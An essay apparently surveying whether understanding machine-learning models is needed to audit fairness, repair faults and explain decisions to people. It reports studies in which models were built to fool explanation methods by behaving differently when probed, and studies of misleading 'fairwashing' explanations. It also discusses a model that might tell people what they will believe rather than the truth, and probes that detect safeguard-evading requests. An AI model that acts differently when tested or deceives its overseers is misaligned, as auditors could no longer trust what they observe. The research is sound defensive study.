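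*Fairness in Deep Learning* (2019), a survey, is more hopeful about attribution, suggesting that a model discriminates by race if it relies mostly on applicants' surnames and postcodes. In this example, an attribution method would correctly rank the postcode first. But if equal shares of both groups lived in postcode 1, the model's attributions would be the same and its approval ratio would be 1. To tell the two situations apart, the auditor must know where members of each group live, which is a fact about the city rather than the model.

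A model can also achieve demographic parity because it uses group membership. Suppose the bank changes the model so that it also approves 50 members of group B from outside postcode 1. It now approves 80 people from each group. Gillis and Spiess similarly found that forbidding a lender to use certain inputs does not guarantee equal loan prices and can widen the gap between groups, so they propose that regulators test the prices instead.

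### What explanations are supposed to add

Many researchers nonetheless expect explanations to make AI systems fairer. Deck and colleagues reviewed 175 articles, published from 2016 onwards, and found seven typical claims. According to these articles, explanations help people to:

- achieve fairness in general
- report whether a model meets a formal standard of fairness
- trace the sources of unfairness
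- reduce unfairness
- judge for themselves whether a system is fair
- see systems as fairer
- build their own ideas of fairness into a model.

Deck and colleagues reject the views that explanation is necessary or sufficient for fairness. Comparing approval rates doesn't require an explanation of the model, and the postcode model is easy to understand but still shuts out most of group B. Some of the articles treat explanation as necessary, as Leslie does, and others treat it as sufficient, including one that says explainability can "guarantee" fairness.

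Deck and colleagues are especially critical of articles that treat a low attribution to race or sex as proof of demographic parity. The two versions of the postcode model show that a model can have either one without the other. Deck and colleagues also doubt that helping people see systems as fairer is a good aim in itself. In some experiments, explanations made people more confident in a system's fairness even when the researchers had described the system as unfair. They suggest that a better aim is for people to think a system is fair only when it is.

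Explanations can still sometimes help people consider whether a model should use a certain factor at all. In *Explaining Models*, Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019) tested whether explanations help people notice unfairness. They trained a simple model on the COMPAS data, including race, and showed its predictions to more than 160 people with four kinds of explanation. One kind explicitly showed when changing a defendant's race would have changed the prediction, which was true in only 23 cases, all of them borderline. Another described how much each factor counted in the model overall. Different kinds of explanation were better at exposing different problems, and people's existing views about using race also affected their judgements.

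An auditor could also have found those 23 cases without the explanations, by changing the race in every file and running the model again. The explanations were a convenient way to tell people about the problem.

### Explanations that hide discrimination

Explanations can also make discrimination harder to find. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, showed how a dishonest company could answer an auditor who asks how its opaque model works. The company trains a second model, a short list of readable rules that imitates the first, and presents the rules as the explanation. Many different lists imitate the opaque model fairly well, so the company can choose one that looks fair. The program that Aïvodji and colleagues wrote searches for lists with a low value of:

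(1 − β) × disagreement with the opaque model + β × unfairness + λ × number of rules

A company that cares more about looking fair sets β higher, and a higher λ gives a shorter list of rules. On census income data and on ProPublica's data, the program found rules that closely matched an unfair model's decisions but were considerably fairer.

The postcode model shows why this is possible. It approves 80 people from group A and 30 from group B. A list of rules that approved the same people plus 34 more from group B would have a ratio of 64 to 80, or 0.8, and pass the four-fifths rule. It would still agree with the real model in 166 of 200 cases, or 83%. An auditor who looked only at the rules and their accuracy could be satisfied, but if she counted the bank's real approvals, she would get a ratio of 30 to 80, or 0.375.

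Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, deceived both explanation methods. LIME and SHAP feed a model altered cases, which often look odd, for example because they combine details that rarely occur together. A computer can therefore learn to recognise them. The researchers built a model that discriminated when it received a real case but used a harmless factor when it recognised an altered one.

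Slack and colleagues tried this on the records of 6,172 defendants from ProPublica's data. The model predicted reoffending for every African American defendant and for nobody else. They report that neither LIME nor SHAP identified race as an important factor in any of the test cases. Instead, the explanations pointed to a meaningless factor that the researchers had added to the data.

Carmakers once used the same trick with diesel cars, which detected the official emissions test and cleaned the exhaust properly only while it lasted. Biewer and colleagues first developed their method to catch such cars by varying the test. But paired tests and the group's fairness monitor also rely on invented cases, which a company could try to detect. That should be harder when the invented applicants are realistic, as they were in the résumé studies. The trick doesn't work on records of real decisions,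 although a company could falsify them.

Later work has not removed the problem. In *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) found that misleading rules still matched an unfair model on new cases, and that rules made for one model could also work for another. They concluded that such deception will be hard to detect, and proposed calculating how much the unfairness varies among all the explanations that closely match a model. If the range is wide, a company can easily choose a flattering one. *SHLIME* (2025) is one attempt to make LIME and SHAP harder to manipulate.

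Popoola and Sheppard go further, saying that post-hoc methods that use only a model's inputs and outputs can never certify that it reasons fairly. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* recommends inherently interpretable models. Such a model would prevent both kinds of deception, because its rules are what it computes. But it would not be enough to reveal discrimination, because someone can read the rule "approve postcode 1" without realising what it does to group B.

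### Where outcome audits run out

The most common difficulty is that some groups are small. ProPublica compared defendants of the same age, sex and criminal record, and found that Black defendants were 45% more likely than white ones to get a medium or high score. For Native Americans, the odds of such a score were about four times those of white defendants. But there were so few Native American defendants that the true figure could have been anything from slightly below the white defendants' odds to 18 times as high. If the auditor can run the model herself, she can test it on as many made-up Native American defendants as she needs. If she has only the records, she might learn more from reading the model than from the statistics.

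Missing group data can make a comparison impossible, as with ethnicity in the Swedish breast-screening trial. Understanding the model can occasionally make up for the missing data. Someone who knew that the bank approved only applicants from postcode 1 could use a census to find how many members of each group live there, and estimate the ratio without any applicants' files.

Other difficulties come from the definition of discrimination. American law generally treats it as deciding "because of" a characteristic such as race, as Xiang (2021) notes, so it depends on causes as well as rates. Counterfactual fairness, a standard from 2017, turns this into a formula:

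P(Ŷ_A←a = 1 | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_A←b = 1 | X = x, A = a)

X stands for everything else the bank knows about the applicant, and the arrow means "if her group had been". The decision must be the same as it would have been if she had belonged to the other group. Changing the label in her file is not enough to check this, because her group may have affected the rest of the file. If landlords in postcode 1 turned away members of group B, she might have lived there and got the loan had she been in group A, so the model would be counterfactually unfair to her. If group membership had nothing to do with where people live, the model would meet the standard.

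The bank's records could look the same in both cases. Looking inside the model would not help either, because the auditor needs to know about the housing market. Deck and colleagues cite Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann, who doubt that the question makes sense. They argue that many supposed effects of a person's sex are part of what it means socially to be a man or a woman. On that view, nobody can change a person's sex while keeping everything else about them fixed.

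An audit of a model may also reveal little about what happens to people. Narayanan (2025) argues in *What if algorithmic fairness is a category error?* that the statistical properties of algorithms have at best a "nebulous relationship" with real outcomes. The recruiters and bankers in the European Commission's experiment often ignored the AI system's advice, so the fairness of the advice was a poor guide to the fairness of their choices. An auditor can partly address this by measuring the final decisions, but Narayanan also thinks that looking for discrimination misses many other harms these systems cause.

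### Are outcomes enough?

Krishnan extends her argument in *Against Interpretability* to discrimination, saying that people can pursue fairness directly, for example by looking at how outcomes are distributed across groups. ProPublica's work supports her, since the reporters found a large difference in error rates without knowing the formula.

But equal outcomes can hide unequal treatment. The bank in the earlier example limits debt to 40% of income for men and 35% for women. Of 100 men who apply, 60 are below their limit. The women who apply have lower debts, so 60 out of 100 are below theirs too. The approval ratio is 1, although the bank holds women to a stricter standard. To discover this, the auditor has to compare men and women with the same debts. She can do that with paired tests, without examining the model's internals, but she does need to learn how the model treats debt and sex,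 which she can't learn from the overall outcomes alone.

Unequal outcomes also don't show whether the reasons for them were acceptable. The bank might use the postcode for home loans because houses outside postcode 1 often flood. Or it might use the postcode because people outside postcode 1 defaulted more often in the past, after other lenders had charged them higher rates for years. The ratio is 0.375 either way. Many people would accept the first reason and object to the second. To judge whether the bank's reason is acceptable, someone has to know both that the model relies on the postcode and why the postcode predicts repayment.

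Krishnan is right about measuring gaps between groups, and that an auditor can often do without the model's internals. But she is wrong if the auditor must also judge the grounds for the model's decisions, because that requires understanding at least its general pattern of behaviour. If the model has only a few inputs, the auditor can find that pattern by changing them one at a time, but this becomes impractical with thousands of card transactions for each applicant. The auditor could still measure the gap, but might need a readable model, or a reliable way to study the model's internals, to find out which purchases produced it.

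## When does understanding only help to find and fix faults?

After a team measures a gap between men's and women's approval rates, someone still has to repair the system to close it. Repair takes four steps: noticing a fault, finding its cause, changing the system, and confirming that the change worked. A team may need to understand the system for one of these steps but not for the others. It can usually confirm a repair just by repeating the test that revealed the fault and checking that the system still does everything else it should.

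### A health-care algorithm with the wrong target

American hospitals and insurers use algorithms to choose patients for extra care, such as more appointments and help from dedicated nurses. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a widely used algorithm at a large hospital, using the records of 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients. Patients with scores in the top 3% automatically qualified for the extra-care programme.

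The researchers didn't need to know how the algorithm worked to notice the fault or simulate a fairer selection. They noticed the fault by comparing patients' scores with how ill they were. At the score where patients began to qualify automatically, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. In the simulation, the researchers replaced healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

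To find the cause, the researchers looked at what the developer had trained the algorithm to predict, which was each patient's medical costs in the following year. The algorithm did not use race, and it predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. But Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so even an algorithm that predicted costs perfectly would have underrated their illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that Black patients may have had more trouble getting to a doctor, trusted doctors less or received different treatment.

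The researchers trained three new algorithms in the same way, each with a different target, and looked at the 3% of patients each one scored highest.

| Target | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Costs of emergency visits and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

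The developer confirmed the problem in its own data on 3.7 million patients. Black patients there had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When the developer and the researchers tried a target that combined health with cost and repeated the original measurement, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

This repair depended heavily on understanding the design goal and American health care. Nobody had to know how much weight the algorithm gave to a diagnosis or a prescription. Obermeyer and colleagues say that changing how the algorithm was fitted was unnecessary, and that choosing a better target takes "deep understanding of the domain". They did need access to the algorithm's target and data, which outside researchers rarely get.

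Doctors' judgement was a poor substitute for this repair. They reviewed patients with scores in the top 45% and could enrol those they thought would benefit. Of the patients who eventually enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% if patients with the same scores had been chosen at random.

### Cues that nobody suspected

In the hospital case, the researchers knew what to compare, but a fault is harder to notice when a model gets the right answers for a reason nobody has thought of. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, examined a model that recognised horses in a standard collection of 9,963 photographs and did well on the usual test. They used a method that divides the model's score for an image among its pixels, and displayed the result as a heatmap.

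For some photographs, the heatmap highlighted the lower left corner instead of the horse. About a fifth of the horse pictures had a tag there naming their source, and the model had learned to use it to identify horses. When the researchers cut the tag out, the model's confidence in the answer "horse" fell sharply. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the model's answer changed from "car" to "horse".

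The heatmap helped the researchers notice the fault, and they confirmed it by editing the pictures. Testing the model on photographs from another source might have shown that it was unreliable, but not why. A developer who already suspected the tag could have skipped the heatmap and started by editing the Ferrari picture.

People can miss faults when they inspect heatmaps by eye. A neural network in the same study had learned to recognise aeroplanes partly from the padding that the researchers added to make the images square. For aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue, like the sky around them. The researchers missed the network's reliance on padding when they inspected the heatmaps, and found it only after a program sorted the heatmaps into groups. They then changed the padding, which had a large effect on the network's answers.

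Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested more systematically whether explanations reveal such cues. They trained models on X-rays and dog photographs in which one category always came with a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. To check whether a model had learned the cue, they added it to images the model had placed in other categories. They counted the model as faulty if it then placed more than 85% of those images in the category linked to the cue.

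The researchers then tried heatmaps, scores for how much a named concept matters, and lists of the most influential training images. Heatmaps could pick out a tag or stripes if the researchers knew what to look for and used images that contained them. On images without them, none of the three methods reliably showed that anything was wrong. The blur was hard to detect even when the researchers knew about it. Heatmaps also tended to highlight a tag when the model was not using it, which could lead a developer to try to repair a fault that did not exist.

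Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before, how strongly they would recommend a dog-breed model, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). People who were not warned about possible false cues gave a faulty model a median rating of 3 with any of the explanations and 4 without one. The explanations may have made them slightly warier, but not enough to reject the model. Among people who were warned, only those shown concept scores rejected it, with a median rating of 2.

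*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) replies to *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective* that some post-hoc explanations may be effective at revealing unknown cues, but a developer can't count on today's explanations to do so. Existing tools also lack some basic checks for unfairness. Of the four that Alikhademi, Drobina and Richardson examined in *Can Explainable AI Explain Unfairness?* (2021), none had a feature for examining sensitive attributes such as race, and only one could compare accuracy between groups.

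Testing on new data can often reveal an unsuspected cue without any explanation, but not if the data contain the same misleading pattern, as they could have with the pneumonia model.

### Removing race and gender from a model's internals

Keita and colleagues cite 12-point gaps in favour of Black and female applicants from *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025). Karvonen and Marks gave language models real résumés, changed only the names, which signalled race and gender, and asked the models whether to interview each applicant. They also tried four instructions against bias, from a short reminder about discrimination law to a detailed set of fairness principles.

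The instructions worked in a simple test, where the four openly available models had racial gaps of less than 2 percentage points. The instructions stopped working when the researchers added a company's name, location and description of its culture. With details about Meta, Mistral Small 24B's gap grew from 2 points to 11. Three commercial models also developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Asking those models to reason before answering removed the gaps, but they returned when the researchers told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

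Reading the models' reasoning did not reveal the problem. The researchers studied 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the applicant's apparent race or gender changed. Its written reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

The researchers then edited the internals of the four open models. At each layer, a model's activity is a long list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. They took these steps:

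1. They ran the model on invented texts about Black and white people and averaged its activity for each group.
2. They drew a line from one average to the other, after adjusting for how much each number normally varies. This gave a direction in the space that tracks race.
3. They found the midpoint between the two averages along that direction.
4. Whenever the model read a résumé, they moved its activity to the midpoint and left every other direction unchanged.

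They did the same for gender. For a single direction, the edit is:

v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

Here v is the model's activity, u is the direction, v · u is the position of v along it, and b is the midpoint between the two groups' averages. If those averages are 2 and 6, b is 4. For a résumé at 5.5, the edit subtracts 1.5 to bring it to 4. A résumé at 2.5 also ends up at 4, so the model can no longer use this direction to tell the applicants apart.

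The edit reduced the gaps to less than 1 point in most cases and less than 2.5 in all of them. It also worked when the only sign of race was membership of a college's alumni network, although the researchers had found the direction using other texts. The edited models scored 0.1 to 3.7 percentage points lower on MMLU, a broad exam for language models. A cruder edit that completely erased the direction left some models unable to give valid answers.

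This repair required some knowledge of the models' internals, but Karvonen and Marks did not find out why details about an employer produce bias. They suspected the phrases about diversity in Meta's description of itself, but the commercial models' bias remained after they removed those phrases. They could repair the open models without fully explaining the bias, and they confirmed the repair by comparing interview decisions again.

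The study shows that editing a model's internals can work better than giving it instructions, but the researchers did not compare the edit with retraining, so this doesn't establish that the edit was required. An employer would also need the model's weights to make such an edit, and companies that sell access to commercial models usually don't provide them.

### Repairs that need no diagnosis

Other repairs leave the internals alone. The simplest is to give some training examples more weight than others. Suppose a bank trains a model on past decisions in which its officers approved 620 of 1,000 men and 480 of 1,000 women. Overall, they approved 55%. If approval had been unrelated to sex, they would have approved 550 from each group, so the bank divides the expected number by the actual one:

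| | Actual number | Expected number | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women approved | 480 | 550 | 1.15 |
| Women refused | 520 | 450 | 0.87 |
| Men approved | 620 | 550 | 0.89 |
| Men refused | 380 | 450 | 1.18 |

With these weights, men and women have equal approval rates in the training data. The bank retrains the model and measures its approval rates again. It needs to know each past applicant's sex and result, but not why the officers approved fewer women or how the old model used the data.

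The bank could also keep the model and lower the cut-off score for women until the approval rates match. This is quick, but it openly treats applicants differently because of their sex, which the law may forbid. A developer can train a language model further on pairs of résumés that differ only in the name and have the same correct answer. That can take a lot of computing power and labelled data, and the model may lose other abilities. Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025) report in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* that changing models, training methods and cut-offs has had mixed success in health care, and they propose working on the data instead.

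These methods can reduce a gap while leaving its cause in place. A lower cut-off for Black patients would have brought more of them into the hospital's programme, but within each group, the algorithm would still have put patients with high expected costs ahead of sicker patients with lower ones. Retraining it on more cost records wouldn't have changed that. Knowing the cause led the researchers to a better fix, although a team that tried several prediction targets and compared the results might have found the same one.

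### Tools for reading internals against simpler methods

Experiments that compare tools for reading internals with simpler methods give a better idea of how much the tools add. Many of these experiments use sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activity into features like those Bricken's team found, with only a few active at a time. The simpler method is often a linear probe, a classifier that learns from labelled examples to detect one thing in a model's activity.

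In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported testing how well both methods detect harmful requests to a language model. They tried the trained detectors on new requests, including some that used unfamiliar tricks to get past the model's safeguards. The linear probe was nearly perfect. A detector that used a single autoencoder feature could not fit even the training examples, while one that used about 20 features fit them but did distinctly worse on the new requests.

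The features did help the team debug its data. The team used them to find that the harmful and harmless training examples differed in irrelevant ways, such as whether they ended in brackets, and removed these differences before the comparison. Smith and colleagues think they could probably have found the problem without autoencoders, given more time. They decided to give basic research on the method a lower priority.

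Other teams have found much the same. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that autoencoders did not consistently beat simpler methods, which did about as well at finding false cues and poor data. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, they write that promising results kept disappearing once they looked hard for a strong rival method. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), on monitoring how AI agents use software tools, reports that probes on a model's raw activity beat probes on autoencoder features on every measure of prediction. It still recommends the features because people can inspect them to trace a fault to its cause.

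That argument is reasonable if the features do help people find causes, but a recent experiment gives reason to doubt that they do. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent look for odd behaviour in language models and investigate it by editing the prompts. In one case, Gemma-3-27B explained a short piece of code that picks a random number. The code multiplied a random fraction by 10, rounded down and added 2, so it could return anything from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9 or made a similar mistake in 26 of 30 answers. When the agent renamed the code's two settings from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in only one of 30 answers.

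The agent found a cause that a programmer could act on without looking inside Gemma. An investigation like this takes 5 to 15 experiments and costs about $1 to $2.

The researchers then asked other AI agents to predict which edits would change a model's behaviour. Some saw only the conversation, while others could also use one of three tools that read internals, including a sparse autoencoder. None of the tools improved the predictions. Their output usually contained references to both what the edit would change and the behaviour, but almost never a claim that one caused the other. Karvonen and colleagues did not let the agents change the internals, though doing so might have revealed more. The same kinds of tools have helped in other tests, where researchers trained a model to hide something.

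Simple methods have also matched the tools at repair. Marks, Rager and colleagues introduced SHIFT, a method in which people look through a model's autoencoder features and switch off the irrelevant ones. They tested it on a classifier that used short biographies to label people as nurses or professors. In the training data, gender matched profession perfectly, so the classifier learned to rely on gender. It was right only 63% of the time on biographies where the two were unrelated. Switching off 55 features and retraining raised its accuracy to 93%, but training a classifier on balanced data worked just as well.

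*SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* describes an easier repair, which is to delete words such as "she" and "Mrs" from the biographies before training. This gave 93.7% accuracy, but the result depended on which layer of the language model the classifier used. At the layer used in the original experiment, accuracy was 86.5%. The post concludes that the test was too easy to show whether SHIFT is useful.

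Knowing what information a model represents internally does not guarantee that anyone can make the model use it. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave two language models 400 descriptions of patients, 144 of whom were in danger. Qwen 2.5 7B's output identified the danger in 65 of these cases and missed it in 79. Yet a linear probe on its internals separated dangerous from harmless cases with an AUC of 0.982. The researchers tried to correct Qwen and the second model, Steerling-8B, by changing the models' internals as they ran.

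| Change to the internals | Missed dangers corrected | Correct warnings lost |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling: switch off concepts linked to danger | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling: switch off random concepts | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Qwen: strengthen autoencoder features linked to danger | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen: shift activity slightly towards that of correct warnings | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 |
| Qwen: shift it strongly, one layer later | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

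The best method corrected only a quarter of the cases in which Qwen had missed a danger. On Steerling, choosing concepts for their link to danger worked no better than choosing them at random. The autoencoder result is weaker evidence against using autoencoders, because the researchers trained theirs on only 400 cases and about 1,455 of its features were active at a time, so it was not very sparse.

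The probe's score may also overstate how much information about danger Qwen's activations contained. Doctors had invented 200 of the cases, of which 132 were dangerous, and the other 200 were real messages, of which only 12 were dangerous. A probe that only told invented cases from real ones would have an AUC of about 0.83. If the probe does work on real messages, a hospital could use it as a separate alarm without changing Qwen.

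*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that interpretability could expose the internal failure behind a behaviour. Debugging a model this way would require a stable part of the model to which a fault can be traced, predictable effects from changing that part, and clear criteria for success. The paper argues that current methods fall short of these requirements.

Marks, who also worked on SHIFT and the hiring study, complained in an online discussion of the DeepMind results that researchers had often chosen tasks where there was little reason to expect interpretability to help. But he accepts that simple methods have done better than he expected, and that this makes interpretability less important for such tasks.

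### When testing is not enough

Simple methods work well on faults that people can reproduce. If a fault affects a share p of inputs, the chance of seeing it at least once in n random tests is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a fault affects one input in a million, a team that runs a million tests has a 63% chance of seeing it, and needs about three million tests for a 95% chance. After a repair, the team would need about three million more tests without a failure to be 95% confident that the fault now affects fewer than one input in a million. This is not feasible if a doctor has to judge each test.

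Once the team has seen one failure, it can test similar inputs, as the agent did with Gemma. But it may not know what else triggers the fault. The team would then need to understand the mechanism to show that the fault was gone, unless it could make the fault harmless another way, such as by having a person approve every risky action. Current tools may not provide that understanding. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested four types of autoencoder on artificial data whose true features they knew. Three of the four recovered only 7% to 9% of those features, so a team using such a tool could easily miss a fault that was still there.

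A team may also need to understand a model to repair one behaviour without changing others. An employer might want a model to ignore gender when it rates applicants but to recognise it when it checks old decisions for discrimination. Deleting names from all the data would spoil the second task. Shan and Mueller, in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, switched off selected autoencoder features in Gemma-2-9B. This reduced the model's racial and gender stereotypes about professions without making it worse at recognising what names suggest about people.

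The employer could avoid the problem by using two models, or by hiding names only when the model rates applicants. It could also retrain the model and test it on both tasks. Understanding the model is required if the repair must leave its other behaviour unchanged in situations nobody has thought to test.

Marks thinks interpretability is most valuable when no available data can separate a bad reason for a model's answers from a good one. Suppose developers train a model to give answers that people rate as correct. The model could learn to give the answer it computes to be right, or the answer it predicts people will believe. The two answers are the same whenever people judge correctly, so neither reweighting nor retraining on those examples would favour the honest model. Someone who could tell the two mechanisms apart inside the model could remove the bad one.

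Another participant in the discussion doubted that this would happen often if developers put as much effort into improving data as into interpretability. That is a fair reply for the nurses and professors, since anyone can collect biographies of male nurses. Developers can also include questions that people often get wrong but whose answers experts know. But they cannot do this for questions that no expert can answer, and a model may not be honest on those even if it is honest on the questions experts can answer.

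## Are people owed an understanding of decisions made about them?

A bank can repair its model without telling the people it refused what went wrong. Suppose one of those refusals was correct, because the applicant would not have repaid, and explaining it would improve neither that decision nor any later one. Many people would still say the bank owes her an explanation. Some philosophers agree and have tried to say why. Others think she has no right to one, or that something else would serve her better.

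This is a moral question, separate from the legal rights to an explanation that some countries have created. If the bank owes her an explanation, accurate and fair results cannot replace it.

### Planning ahead and correcting mistakes

In 2009, Washington, D.C. introduced IMPACT, a model that rated schoolteachers so the city could find and dismiss weak ones. Teachers who lost their jobs could find nobody to explain why. Sarah Bax, a maths teacher, asked how the city could justify judging people by a measure it could not explain. Vredenburgh (2022) argues in *The Right to Explanation* that people in this position have a right to an explanation.

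She treats a right as a limit on what decision-makers may do. The limit must protect an important and widespread interest that is under threat, protect it better than the alternatives would, and have costs that nobody could reasonably reject. Her argument runs as follows:

1. People have an important interest in "informed self-advocacy", which means putting their interests to decision-makers, planning around the rules and getting mistakes corrected.
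2. Powerful institutions that people cannot avoid threaten this interest when they are opaque.
3. People cannot advocate for themselves well without explanations, and other information is a poor substitute.
4. Institutions can give good enough explanations at a tolerable cost.
5. People therefore have a right to explanations from these institutions.

Planning and correcting mistakes depend on each other. Someone who wants a mortgage in five years needs to know whether the bank will give the most weight to her savings, her debts or her time in one job. But spending five years on a plan makes sense only if she can get a mistake in the bank's decision corrected.

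The third premise is the one that a substitute for explanation could defeat. For example, an auditor might find unfairness without explaining anything to the people affected. Vredenburgh answers with the case of Kyle Behm, who applied for several low-skilled service jobs in 2012 and 2013 and got none of them. A friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest result, on a personality test. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, suspected discrimination and filed a complaint. Most applicants have no lawyer in the family and would not know from a bad score alone that they had grounds to complain. Vredenburgh concludes that they need to know the rules and the reasons for them.

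The case shows that a score alone is not enough, but a regulator who routinely checked such tests could have caught any discrimination without Behm's help. Vredenburgh herself accepts that in hiring, employers may only have to explain themselves once there is evidence of unfairness. But the regulator could not have told Behm whether to keep applying for the same kind of job.

Vaassen (2022), in *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*, bases his argument on this need to plan. He imagines GOV-1, a system that chooses people for government jobs from a questionnaire and does it better than any team of humans or any other algorithm. The government takes responsibility for GOV-1's mistakes, and rejected applicants can have their case reconsidered without AI. But nobody knows how GOV-1 weighs the answers, so a student who wants a government job cannot tell whether to work for higher grades, go abroad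 on an exchange or stay in the student union.

Vaassen argues that people are autonomous only if they can shape their lives according to their own goals, which requires knowing what affects the decisions that change their lives. An opaque system hides this from them, so it can undermine their autonomy even if it is accurate and fair. A second opinion would not help the student, because it comes after she has made her choices.

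This argument is weaker when the person can change nothing, but even then an explanation may be worth having. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, points out that someone a health insurer rejects for an existing illness can look for another insurer or vote for a different health system. Rubel, Castro and Pham, in *What we informationally owe each other*, separate practical agency, the ability to act effectively on one's values, from cognitive agency, control over one's beliefs and attitudes. An applicant who can do nothing about a refusal may still want to know whether to blame herself, the bank or bad luck.

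### Due consideration and legitimate power

Vredenburgh and Vaassen ask what an applicant could do with an explanation. Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023), in *What We Owe to Decision-Subjects*, look at how the decision-maker behaves. They argue that decision-makers owe consideration to the people they judge, and that using an automated system sometimes violates this duty. The duty covers how decision-makers handle evidence and how they act on it. The paper discusses accuracy, evidence that a decision-maker ignores, and evidence that would be morally wrong to use.

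A bank that relies on an opaque score may not know whether the model ignored an applicant's years of on-time rent payments or counted her neighbours' debts against her. Even if the refusal happens to be correct, she has a complaint, just as a student does when a teacher gives her essay the right mark without reading it.

This explains well how a correct decision can still wrong someone. But it mainly requires the bank to understand what the model does with the evidence. The bank could do that and consider the application properly without telling the applicant anything.

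In *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, Lazar thinks that decision-makers owe explanations mainly to the political community. He notes that governments and companies use AI to exercise power, shaping the prospects and choices of people who cannot do the same to them. Except where the stakes are overwhelming, he argues, power is acceptable only if the powerful use it for good ends, follow proper procedures and have the right to exercise it. The public must be able to tell whether the procedures are proper and the right exists, and it can do so only if the powerful can explain how they decide.

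Lazar illustrates the need for publicity with a town that appoints 1,000 litter constables by a secret random draw and keeps no record. One of them orders you to pick up litter you did not drop. The town did appoint her, but she cannot show it, and Lazar doubts that her order gives you any reason to obey.

The duty Lazar describes is owed to the community, so organisations can often meet it by explaining a system as a whole, and sometimes by explaining it only to elected representatives. An army, for example, should explain its AI-assisted decisions in a secure setting to the representatives of the people it protects, but not to the enemy. This argument entitles a refused applicant to less explanation than Vredenburgh's does. Lazar also allows that private companies may not have to meet every procedural standard that binds a government, unless they are governing on the public's behalf.

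Lazar considers the objection that accuracy matters more than understanding, as when a patient prefers an unexplained treatment that works better. He answers that medicine is a special case because trials can show that a treatment works, patients have good reason to trust their doctors, and both want the patient to recover. A bank usually cannot check its refusals this way, and its interests often differ from its applicants'.

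### One refusal, three challenges

What a person needs to know also depends on what she wants to challenge. Buijsman names three possible faults in a decision: incorrect data, missing information and faulty reasoning. Suppose a bank's opaque model refuses Clara a loan. Her file lists an income of £27,000, debts of £10,800 and three addresses in two years.

First, suppose the debts include a £2,000 car loan that Clara has already paid off. She can spot the error as soon as she sees the data the bank used. The bank can correct the figure and rerun the model, and neither of them has to know how the model weighs debts.

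Now suppose every entry is right, but Clara has just signed a contract for a better-paid job. She will see from the list of data that the contract is missing. If the model cannot take it into account, a loan officer can reconsider her application. So for this challenge too, she needs to see the data rather than an explanation of the model.

Finally, suppose the file is correct and complete, but the model counted Clara's three addresses heavily against her. She might argue that tenants often have to move when a landlord sells, and that moving says little about whether they repay. She cannot make this argument from the file, which shows that the bank knew about her addresses but not that they mattered. She needs the grounds of the decision: which facts counted against her, roughly how much, and why the bank thinks they should.

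An officer who makes a new decision might approve Clara's loan, or refuse it for reasons she can dispute. But the model's reasoning would still be unexamined, and the next tenant who applies will face the same obstacle.

The division is less clear if the bank uses thousands of card transactions. Clara could have all the data and still struggle to find the one wrong entry that led to the refusal. Knowing the grounds would help her, but she wouldn't need to know them if she had enough time or someone checked the data for her.

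She may not need a full account of her own case to challenge the reasoning. Australia's "Robodebt" system looked for overpaid benefits by averaging each person's yearly income across fortnights. Someone who earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight. The system could then demand repayment of benefits they had rightly claimed while out of work. Vredenburgh reports that once campaigners had publicised the method, people could correct mistaken debts without a detailed explanation of their own notices. An opaque credit model, however, may have no rule that can be stated as briefly as Robodebt's.

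### What would have changed the result

In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) propose telling people what would have led to a different decision. They want to help people understand a decision, contest it and get a better result next time. They argue that none of these aims requires explaining the system's internal logic.

To find a counterfactual explanation, a computer searches for an altered application that would succeed and is as close as possible to the real one. It looks for a low value of:

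λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

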